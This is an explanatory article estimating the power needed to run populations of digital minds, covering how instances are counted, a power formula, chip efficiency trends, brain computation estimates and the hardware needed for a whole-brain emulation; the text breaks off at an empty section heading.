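# The energy demand of digital minds, from one instance to terawatt computing complexes

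## How the power needed by a population of minds is calculated

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that resembles one, running on computers. The term covers AI systems with mind-like traits such as goals, a personality and general intelligence. It also covers emulations, which would reproduce a particular brain neuron by neuron and which nobody has yet built at human scale. The term does not imply that such a system is conscious. Running any of these systems takes electricity. One mind might draw about as much as a kitchen appliance. Forecasts of populations run to billions of minds, and in the most speculative proposals they use the output of a star. The power in each case comes from a short calculation, and nearly all the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

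### What counts as one mind

Estimating a population's power demand requires a way to count its minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, identifies digital minds by five traits that an outsider can observe: goals that stay consistent over time and across contexts, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an open-ended physical or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all. An unintelligent system with a coherent personality that learns from its surroundings would qualify. A system that produces intelligent answers but has no stable goals, perception or personality would barely qualify. Shiller also scores how minded a system is by giving each trait one to three points and squaring the total, so a system with ten points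 counts as about twice as minded as one with seven.

The natural unit for counting digital minds is the instance, one running copy of a mind or model doing one stream of work, such as a chat with one person or a coding job. Instances are hard to count because they share hardware. AI companies run their models on clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as GPUs. In Shiller's example, one cluster running one model might supply the conversation of a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts all hundred separately, since each user deals with a separate character.

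The hardware is little help in deciding whether that is right. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model (its architecture and trained weights) from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). They also discuss the thread, which continues when a service switches a conversation from one model to another. Physical instances don't match conversations one to one, because one GPU processes many conversations in parallel and a single conversation can move between servers, with successive steps in New York, Texas and California.

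Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a strong candidate for consciousness, along with two newer proposals that involve the model's persona. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose argument they dispute, thinks too little connects one step of a conversation to the next, and accepts only physical implementations and single forward passes as candidates. A forward pass is one run of the network, and when the model is writing, each pass produces one token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. On Birch's view, a long chat could contain thousands of candidates, one after another. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, examines how clusters interweave the computations of many chats and finds two coherent answers, many minds or at most one, with no clear way to choose between them.

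The way minds are counted doesn't change the power estimate, as long as the number of minds and the computation per mind follow the same convention. Suppose a cluster does 10^17 operations per second and runs a hundred virtual friends. It can be counted as a hundred minds using 10^15 operations per second each, or as one mind using 10^17. The total computation is the same either way, and so is the power. Multiplying the number of virtual friends by the computation of the whole cluster would mix the two conventions and overstate the power a hundredfold.

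### Watts, watt-hours and a ladder of scale

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is a unit of energy equal to 3,600 joules, the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 10-watt bulb uses more than that in five minutes. Watt-hours suit a single event like this, but for a mind that runs for hours the useful figure is watts, as it is for a lamp or a fridge. A gigawatt (10^9 watts) sustained for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

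A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb (Sharma 2026, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*). A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone, without cooling) in November 2026. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

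The top two rungs are figures for the whole world. People consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts 3.6% growth for 2026, which would bring average consumption that year to about 3.4 terawatts (10^12 watts). Power stations generate somewhat more electricity than reaches consumers, and the totals in Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) imply average generation of about 3.6 terawatts in 2025.

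Primary energy is a broader measure still. It includes all the coal, oil, gas, sunlight and other sources that people harness, before engines and power stations lose part of the energy as heat. Statisticians count it in different ways, but 20 terawatts is a close enough estimate. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives 177,000 TWh for 2024, or 20 terawatts. For 2025, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a little over 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the IEA's figure for the same year as 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 terawatts.

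| | Power |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 20 W |
| One AI chip at full load | about 1,000 W |
| One of the largest AI data centres | about 1 GW |
| All AI data centres, capacity at the end of 2025 | about 30 GW |
| All data centres, average over 2025 | 55 GW |
| The brains of all 8.1 billion people | about 160 GW |
| World electricity use, average over 2026 | about 3.4 TW |
| World primary energy | about 20 TW |

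Some of these rows are capacities and some are averages. The 30 gigawatts for AI, from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, is what the facilities could draw in the last quarter of 2025. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh over that year, an average of 18 gigawatts. The figures differ partly because capacity grew during the year, partly because the estimates have different coverage, and partly because data centres do not run at full power all the time.

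### The formula

Write N for the number of minds, c for the operations per second that one mind needs while it runs, u for the share of the time that it runs, and η (the Greek letter eta) for efficiency, the operations that the hardware sustains per joule. The population then draws a power P of

P = N × c × u × PUE / η

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by its IT power. A PUE of 1.3 means that every 100 watts of computing needs another 30 for cooling and for losses in power conversion. Epoch AI assumes peak values of about 1.2 for the biggest operators and 1.4 for the rest. Since PUE cannot fall below 1, eliminating all the overhead in a data centre with a PUE of 1.3 would give a one-time saving of 23% of its power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes efficiency gains of under 5% a year to better buildings, and nearly all the rest to better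 hardware.

The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on approximate numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Chip makers quote efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. Because a watt is a joule per second, this figure equals FLOP per joule, an identity that *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) uses to convert operation counts into joules. For a language model, c is the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens processed per second. Sharma instead calculates operations from power. A civilisation with total power P that spends a fraction f of it on computing gets f × P × η operations per second. Solving for the power, dividing the operations among N minds and adding the cooling gives the formula above.

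If 100 million minds each run half the time, an average of 50 million are running at once. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they need 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Hardware that sustains 10^12 FLOP per joule would draw 50 gigawatts of IT power to supply this, and a PUE of 1.3 would bring the total to 65 gigawatts. Over a year that is about 570 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The brains of 100 million people would need 2 gigawatts.

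The 65-gigawatt figure is correct only if the minds take turns running. If their working hours coincide, as office workers' do, the operator needs 130 gigawatts of capacity and leaves half of it idle for much of the day. Emulated people who can choose their hours would spread the load, but assistants that serve human users in one time zone would be busy at the same times.

The formula only multiplies and divides its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result. Such an error is quite possible for c and η, but the estimate of PUE cannot be far off.

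### Peak and sustained efficiency

Chip makers publish peak efficiency, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Sustained efficiency is what a chip achieves on a real job. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) makes the same distinction and gives as an example the Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their performance per watt on a standard test problem. Precision also affects the comparison, because arithmetic with fewer digits takes less energy, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. In Sharma's table of current hardware, the supercomputer El Capitan sustains 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on 64-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B200 accelerator peaks at about 4 × 10^13 on 4-bit numbers. Most of this nearly 700-fold gap comes from the differences in precision and in how efficiency was measured.

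A chip's own figure also leaves out the equipment around it. By Epoch AI's breakdown, GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and other processors, memory, network switches and cooling use the rest. A whole site therefore performs fewer operations per joule than its chips' figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the entry for a very large campus in Memphis, lists 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second on 946 megawatts of IT power, which works out to a peak of 2.3 × 10^12 per joule.

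Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a sustained value for 2026, arguing that memory access, network traffic, cooling and idle hardware keep actual efficiency well below the manufacturers' figures. This counts cooling twice, because Sharma also divides by a PUE of 1.3. The error is small compared with the other uncertainties, but anyone using the formula should measure η per joule of IT power and let PUE account for cooling and other building overhead.

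An efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule may be generous for the work that AI systems mostly do today. It is more than 40% of the peak for the Memphis site. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations. At 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules, per reply, that is only 5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. The 0.6 includes some energy for training the model; the 0.3 watt-hours that Our World in Data cites for a typical ChatGPT query gives a figure closer to 10^11. Both inputs are rough, but a tenfold shortfall is plausible because a chip that writes text token by token spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At 10^11, the 100 million minds would draw 650 gigawatts instead of 65. Sharma, however, puts production systems at 10^12 to 10^13 *effective* FLOP per joule. Until operators publish measurements, 10^12 is best read as a round number towards the optimistic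 end.

### The brain as a unit of computation

The 10^15 FLOP/s in the example is the brain-equivalent, a common benchmark for the computation of one human brain. It comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods, including one that counts the signals passing between neurons. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

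Estimates for ordinary signalling between neurons, together with learning, run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. In the worked example, the 100 million minds would need between 0.65 gigawatts, less than one large data centre uses, and 6.5 terawatts, about twice the world's electricity use. Sharma prefers a central value of 10^16 within a narrower range of 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the spread to a lack of agreement on what counts as an operation in a brain. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and including the cell's slower chemistry raises the figure.

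The brain-equivalent expresses computation in a unit people can picture, much as horsepower does for engine power. A data centre with a million brain-equivalents of hardware does not contain a million minds. An AI system may also need more or less than 10^15 FLOP/s to do a person's job, because it may work quite differently from a brain. For an AI agent, the right c is the one engineers can count from the model itself. The brain figure is a stand-in for minds that nobody has built yet, and it also shows how much less energy-efficient current hardware is than the brain. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, fifty times the η in the example, and Sharma's higher central value makes the gap 500-fold.

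### When power rises, and where efficiency stops

Power rises over time when the product N × c × u grows faster than η, and falls when it grows more slowly (PUE can change too little to matter). For example, if the population's total computation grows by a factor of 1.6 each year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, power rises by a factor of 1.6/1.4, an increase of about 14% a year.

Suppose that over ten years the example's population grows 100-fold, to 10 billion, while efficiency improves by 40% a year, which compounds to a 29-fold gain. Power then rises by a factor of 100/29, from 65 gigawatts to about 225, or nearly 7% of the world's present electricity use. Power would stay flat if the population grew only 29-fold.

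The 40% comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gives the matching doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's newer overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. The overview's example, a B200 from 2024 with about three times the efficiency of an A100 from 2020, fits the lower rate better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 34% a year for whole machines between 2019 and 2025. The population of 10 billion would draw about 350 gigawatts at 34% and about 500 at 29%, more than double the result at 40%. Another reason to lean towards the lower rates is that part of the past gain came from shortening the numbers used in the calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

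Existing data centres show the same race between growth in computation and gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the record-holding AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record-holder's power capacity has doubled every ten. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency has improved by about 43% a year. All these rates describe peak performance, so applying them to η assumes that efficiency on real work improves as fast as the makers' figures.

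The value of c also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. But developers keep building larger models, and people use more computation as it gets cheaper, which is called the rebound effect.

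Efficiency cannot keep improving by 40% a year forever. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of the efficiency ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips: about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision and 5 × 10^15 at 4-bit. The 16-bit ceiling is 300 times the η in the example. Hardware would reach it in 17 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year, or in 22 years at 29%. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, which shifts the 17-year figure by about five years. Once hardware reaches the ceiling, power would grow as fast as computation unless a new kind of hardware replaced CMOS.

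Physics sets a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.48 × 10^20 bits. This figure is not directly comparable to FLOP per joule, because a single floating-point operation erases many bits, and the limit would not apply to a reversible computer, which erases nothing. If each operation erased a thousand bits, a mind running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need at least about 3 milliwatts, compared with the 1,000 watts used by the hardware in the example.

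## One emulated human brain

The computation an emulation needs (c in the formula) depends on how much of the biology its builders copy, and largely for that reason, estimates for a whole human brain differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Converted into electricity, they range from about a kilowatt to 10 terawatts (half of the world's primary energy use), compared with the 20 watts a human brain uses.

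### Where the brain's 20 watts go

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, compares two ways of estimating how much energy this signalling uses. The physicist Karlheinz Meier added up the energy of individual events. A spike uses about 10^-10 joules, and one transmission at a synapse uses about 10^-14 joules. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the spikes use 10 watts, and 10^15 synapses each receiving one signal a second use another 10 watts.

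The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003) divided the brain's known energy consumption among its functions. He estimated that 28%, or 5.6 watts out of 20, maintains the resting potentials of neurons, the voltage that each cell keeps up across its membrane by pumping ions even when it is silent. Another 10% (2 watts) maintains the resting potentials of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Spikes take 13% (2.6 watts), and releasing and recycling neurotransmitter, together with moving calcium, takes 1% (0.2 watts).

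Sandberg thinks the two accounts roughly agree, but Meier's assigns no energy to resting potentials, which are the largest item in Lennie's. Lennie's breakdown also implies that neurons fire less often. At Meier's energy per spike, the 2.6 watts that Lennie's breakdown assigns to spikes would power 26 billion spikes a second, or one per neuron every four seconds. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is even lower, at 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

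Energy also limits how often neurons can fire. Carlsmith quotes Lennie as finding that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes (Sandberg puts this limit at 3.1). An average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Individual neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, so when some fire that fast, most of the others have to stay quiet. With an average of 0.16, for example, 1% of the neurons could fire 16 times a second if the other 99% were silent. Sandberg concludes that the brain doesn't have the energy for more than about 1% of its neurons to fire at the same time, and probably represents things with small, changing groups of active cells. An emulation can therefore avoid most of the computation by skipping the silent neurons.

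### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s also starts from firing rates. He assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, giving most weight to energy arguments like Lennie's. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at them every second.

He estimates that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one arriving spike. At the low end, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a computer can reproduce with a single addition. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of how finely synapses grade their strengths come to a few bits. The high end covers a published estimate of 40 operations for the way the effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, with some room for anything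 he has missed. Multiplying this range by his range for arrivals per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified formula takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the membrane, need about 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith considers them more detailed than necessary. He expects learning to need no more computation than synaptic transmission, because synapses change slowly. He doesn't expect glia or slow chemical signals to add much either. There are roughly as many glia as neurons, but a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

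The largest uncertainty about firing concerns dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed an artificial network seven layers deep to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence, since a smaller network might predict the output equally well, and puts the chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

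Carlsmith also checked his range against the retina, the brain tissue that people understand best. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, which scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes use far more computation and scale up to 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these high figures little weight because he thinks such networks may be much larger than they need to be, but the figures are still above most of his range.

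Carlsmith asked only about performing tasks, and deliberately left out whether the result would be conscious or would continue a particular person's life. Emulating a specific person leaves less room to simplify, because a shortcut that preserves their ability to do arithmetic might change their temperament or memory.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey with more than 45 contributors, estimates the computing power needed for an emulation that keeps much more of the biology. It models 86 billion neurons, each split into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and 170 trillion synapses whose strength varies with recent use. The simulation updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per simulated second. A neuron needs about 3.5 million FLOP/s and a synapse only 80,000, but there are 2,000 times as many synapses, so they account for 98% of the total of 1.4 × 10^19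 FLOP/s. This is 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure, mostly because Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while the simulation performs eight operations at every synapse at every step. The model still omits long-term learning, so the emulated person could not form lasting memories.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used the energy demand of computers to argue that people need not worry about thinking machines for a long time. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need "in excess of 10 Terawatts of power", against about 10 watts for the brain. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing this gap of 10^12 would take about 40 doublings, or about 120 years.

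Krauss did not say how many operations he assumed. Sandberg inferred the number from the average energy used per operation by the world's computers, which he put at 25 nanojoules. At that rate, ten terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than nearly all published estimates for the brain. The main exception is a proposal by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted the brain's proteins as processors. Sandberg also corrected the doubling time to 1.57 years, based on historical data, which alone would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63.

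The figure of 25 nanojoules per operation is doubtful. Sandberg pairs it with a figure of 2.5 terawatts for all the world's computers, which would have been nearly all the electricity that people used at the time. If computers used only a tenth of that, the average operation used a tenth as much energy, and Krauss's 10 terawatts would power ten times as many. So 4 × 10^20 operations per second is only a rough reconstruction, though a generous one to use, since it exceeds even the biophysical simulation's requirement by a factor of nearly 30.

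Krauss was also wrong to use an average over all computers. Sandberg notes that a good graphics card of the time, the Nvidia Titan X, used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation. On such cards, 4 × 10^20 operations per second would have drawn 16 gigawatts, so Krauss's figure was more than 600 times too high when he published it. On hardware that delivers 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP per joule, Sharma's range, the same computation would draw 40 to 400 megawatts. Even 400 megawatts is less than half the power of one of the biggest AI campuses. At a more cautious 10^11 FLOP per joule, the computation would draw 4 gigawatts, still 2,500 times less than Krauss claimed.

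At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^12 FLOP per joule, the emulation draws one kilowatt. Sandberg warned that anyone who assumes a number of operations and multiplies it by an energy per operation can get whatever answer they want. His more basic objection was that an AI need not do things the way neurons do. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items and a computer takes microseconds, because the computer works on a compact representation of the list while the person has to handle each item with perception, attention and memory. This objection does not apply to an emulation, which has to copy the brain's slower method.

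### How near the brain is to the physical limit

If the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, no machine will ever run an emulation on much less than 20 watts. Sandberg tested this with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature (310 kelvins), the limit is kT ln 2, or 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most 6.7 × 10^21 irreversible operations per second. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is too low, and got a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22. Carlsmith repeats the uncorrected ceiling, rounded to 2 × 10^22, in his review of earlier estimates.

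The correction strengthens one of Sandberg's comparisons. The corrected ceiling allows each of the 8 × 10^14 synapses about 8 million erasures a second. Simulating a synapse with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at one-millisecond steps takes 1.2 million operations a second, so a computer would exceed the limit if each operation erased more than about seven bits (Sandberg's figure was about 17). An ordinary operation on 32-bit numbers erases more than that, so a conventional computer could not run such a simulation on 20 watts at body temperature, however well it was built.

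Counting only the information lost through spikes makes the brain look very wasteful. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf (2010) analysed a simple model of a neural network and found that it loses about one bit per spike. At that rate, a brain averaging one spike per neuron per second would lose 10^11 bits a second. The Landauer limit for that loss is 3 × 10^-10 watts, nearly 11 orders of magnitude below what the brain uses. This estimate assumes that the brain's computation consists of its spikes rather than all the chemistry that produces them, and nobody knows which description is right.

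A later online dispute involved a similar ambiguity. Jacob Cannell, a blogger who writes about AI and brain efficiency, argued that the brain is close to thermodynamic limits. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated that it was about a millionfold away from them. Cannell reasoned that a reliable switch needs around 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer minimum, that a synapse is an analogue device which needs about 6,000 electronvolts to do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, and that wiring inevitably wastes energy too. A reply called *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects each step, arguing that a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit, that physics does not require analogue multiplication, and that moving a bit has no minimum energy. By its account, a digital 8-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32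 electronvolts.

At 10^15 synaptic operations a second, Cannell's 6,000 electronvolts per operation comes to about 1 watt, which would put the brain within a factor of 20 of the limit. The reply's 0.32 electronvolts comes to 50 microwatts, which would put the brain a factor of 400,000 above the limit. In the comments, Cannell explained that he meant the limits of conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so. That qualification removes most of the conflict between the two positions. Thermodynamics allows far greater efficiency in principle, but achieving it would take reversible or superconducting machines that nobody is close to building at scale, and Cannell doubts that they will ever be practical. His limit is more relevant to the power of an emulation over the next few decades, although his estimate of it rests on engineering assumptions that could be wrong.

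### Twenty thousand chips

Running the biophysical simulation exactly as specified, at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would take about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 146 megawatts. Most estimates use the H100, an accelerator from 2022 that draws up to 700 watts. Its fastest circuits multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which suits language models. Brain simulation is too irregular for those circuits and has to use the general-purpose ones, which do 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second.

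Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Each synapse has about 16 bytes of data, and reading all of it 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (2.7 × 10^19 bytes) every second. An H100's memory delivers about 3 terabytes a second, so the simulation would need nine million chips, drawing over 6 gigawatts. If arranging the data more cleverly cut the traffic tenfold, it would still need 900,000 chips and 630 megawatts.

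Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary, because a neuron that fires once a second sends its synapses a spike in only one step out of 10,000. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it reduces the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, according to a 2026 estimate. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay along known exponential curves, so the program can calculate all the change since the last spike when the next one arrives. Each update takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, a synapse therefore needs about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, a reduction by a factor of 800.

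The whole simulation gains much less, because the neurons still need updating at every step. Those updates take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which was 2% of the original total but is nearly all of the new total of 3.2 × 10^17, so the overall saving is 44-fold. Spikes also scatter across memory and between chips, which slows the hardware down, and the 2026 estimate assumes a real saving of 10- to 50-fold. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers then halves it. The result is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. About 4,600 H100s could supply the central case.

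Those 4,600 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, could not store the brain's synapses. The variables that learning requires raise the data per synapse to about 32 bytes, and even after some compression the synapses take up 3.5 petabytes (3.5 × 10^15 bytes). Izhikevich had the same problem years ago. According to Carlsmith, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had the program regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

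| Treatment of synapses | Data to hold | H100 chips | Power at 700 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 3.5 PB | about 40,000 | 28 MW |
| Drop some of the weakest | 2 PB | about 20,000 | 14 MW |
| Drop most of the weakest | 1 PB | about 10,000 | 7 MW |

The lower two rows assume that an emulated person could lose many weak synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a biophysical simulation. All three rows cover only the chips, which use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so the whole site would need roughly 35 megawatts in the central case.

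Chips that mostly hold data might not draw their full 700 watts. In the central case, the arithmetic uses only 23% of the 20,000 chips' computing capacity. If a chip drew 100 watts when only holding data, and its power rose in proportion to the arithmetic up to 700 watts, the average would be about 240 watts per chip. Together the chips would then draw about 5 megawatts instead of 14.

That is probably too optimistic, because the memory would be busy even when the arithmetic circuits were not. Each spike makes the program read and rewrite about 64 bytes at every synapse it reaches, which adds up to 11 petabytes a second if each neuron spikes once a second. Forty thousand H100s have a combined memory bandwidth rated at 120 petabytes a second, but scattered reads and writes reach only 10% to 30% of that. The memory would therefore be busy between 30% and 90% of the time, and memory traffic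 uses a lot of power. The central case probably draws between 5 and 14 megawatts.

This memory traffic also limits the emulation's speed. In the 2026 estimate, an emulation can run at up to about five times real time because the neurons' arithmetic takes 11 microseconds of each 100-microsecond step. But if running in real time keeps the memory busy at least 30% of the time, the emulation could not go much beyond three times real time unless the data were arranged better.

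Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, so the relevant measure of efficiency is gigabytes of memory per watt. The following figures are from Nvidia's published specifications for its later chips.

| Chip | Memory | Maximum power | Memory per watt | Power to hold 2 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 700 W | 0.11 GB | 17.5 MW |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 700 W | 0.20 GB | 9.9 MW |
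| B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 1,000 W | 0.18 GB | 11.1 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 288 GB | 1,400 W | 0.21 GB | 9.7 MW |

The H100 figure is above 14 megawatts because 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 of the chips. Newer chips cut the power by nearly half, but the entire reduction came with the H200. Since then, memory and power draw per chip have grown by about the same proportion. Two petabytes would fit on about 7,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which could still do more arithmetic than the emulation needs.

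Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour, while 35 megawatts of power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs roughly $3,000 an hour.

### Simulations that have run

No simulation has yet matched these projections. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. The program took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. If each GPU drew 300 watts, which was typical for data-centre GPUs of that kind, the chips together drew about 4 megawatts and used about 500 megajoules per simulated second. A brain uses 20 joules per second, so the simulation used about 25 million times as much energy, even though its highly simplified neurons left out most of the biology.

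In 2025 a team from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the whole cortex of a mouse in greater detail on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about 9 million neurons, each built from many connected compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Fugaku draws around 30 megawatts at full load, so simulating one second used nearly a gigajoule. Per neuron, that is about 18,000 times the energy used by the human-scale simulation.

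Scaling the mouse simulation up to 86 billion neurons and speeding it up to real time would multiply Fugaku's power draw by about 300,000, to 9 terawatts. This is almost exactly Krauss's figure, which was calculated by a completely different method. The 14-megawatt estimate therefore assumes an improvement of about 650,000-fold. An H100's general-purpose circuits are perhaps 13 times as efficient as Fugaku's processors, partly because they use lower precision, and spike-driven updating might save another factor of 10 to 50. The remaining factor of 1,000 or more would have to come from simpler neuron models and programs that use the hardware better. That may be achievable, since researchers have never optimised a simulation of this kind for power, but nobody has demonstrated it.

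Neither project produced an emulation, which would have to behave like the brain it copies. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Carlsmith found in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The most advanced worm model now reproduces basic movement, but its synapses are fixed and it cannot learn. A lack of biological data has held this work back far more than a lack of computing power. The same problem is much larger for a human brain.

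### Closing a millionfold gap

An emulation that drew 20 megawatts would use a million times as much power as the brain. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, closing that gap takes about 41 years (1.4⁴¹ is roughly a million). At the slower rate of 29%, it takes about 54 years.

Hardware may stop improving before then. An H100's general-purpose circuits deliver about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, and the CMOS ceiling of 3 × 10^14 is about 1,600 times higher. Chips improving by 40% a year would reach that ceiling in 22 years. A 20-megawatt emulation would then draw about 12 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens and still 600 times what the brain uses. Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guesses that the first human emulation might arrive around the same time, in the late 2040s, though he says he could be off by decades.

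Memory could make the wait longer. Gigabytes per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 in the three years from the H100 to the Blackwell Ultra, or about 22% a year, and a millionfold gain at that rate would take 70 years. Software could shorten the wait by reducing the work the hardware has to do. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the arithmetic by a factor of up to 44, equivalent to as much as 11 years of hardware progress at 40% a year. Further gains might come from training a smaller neural network to imitate the full simulation, which would reduce memory as well as arithmetic. Such a network would probably copy a few seconds of behaviour more easily than the way a person changes over years.

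An emulation could work without matching the brain's 20 watts. One that needed 14 megawatts would use a small fraction of what one large AI campus already draws, so power would not prevent anyone from running a first emulation, but it would limit how many more they could run.

### Energy as an argument against superintelligence

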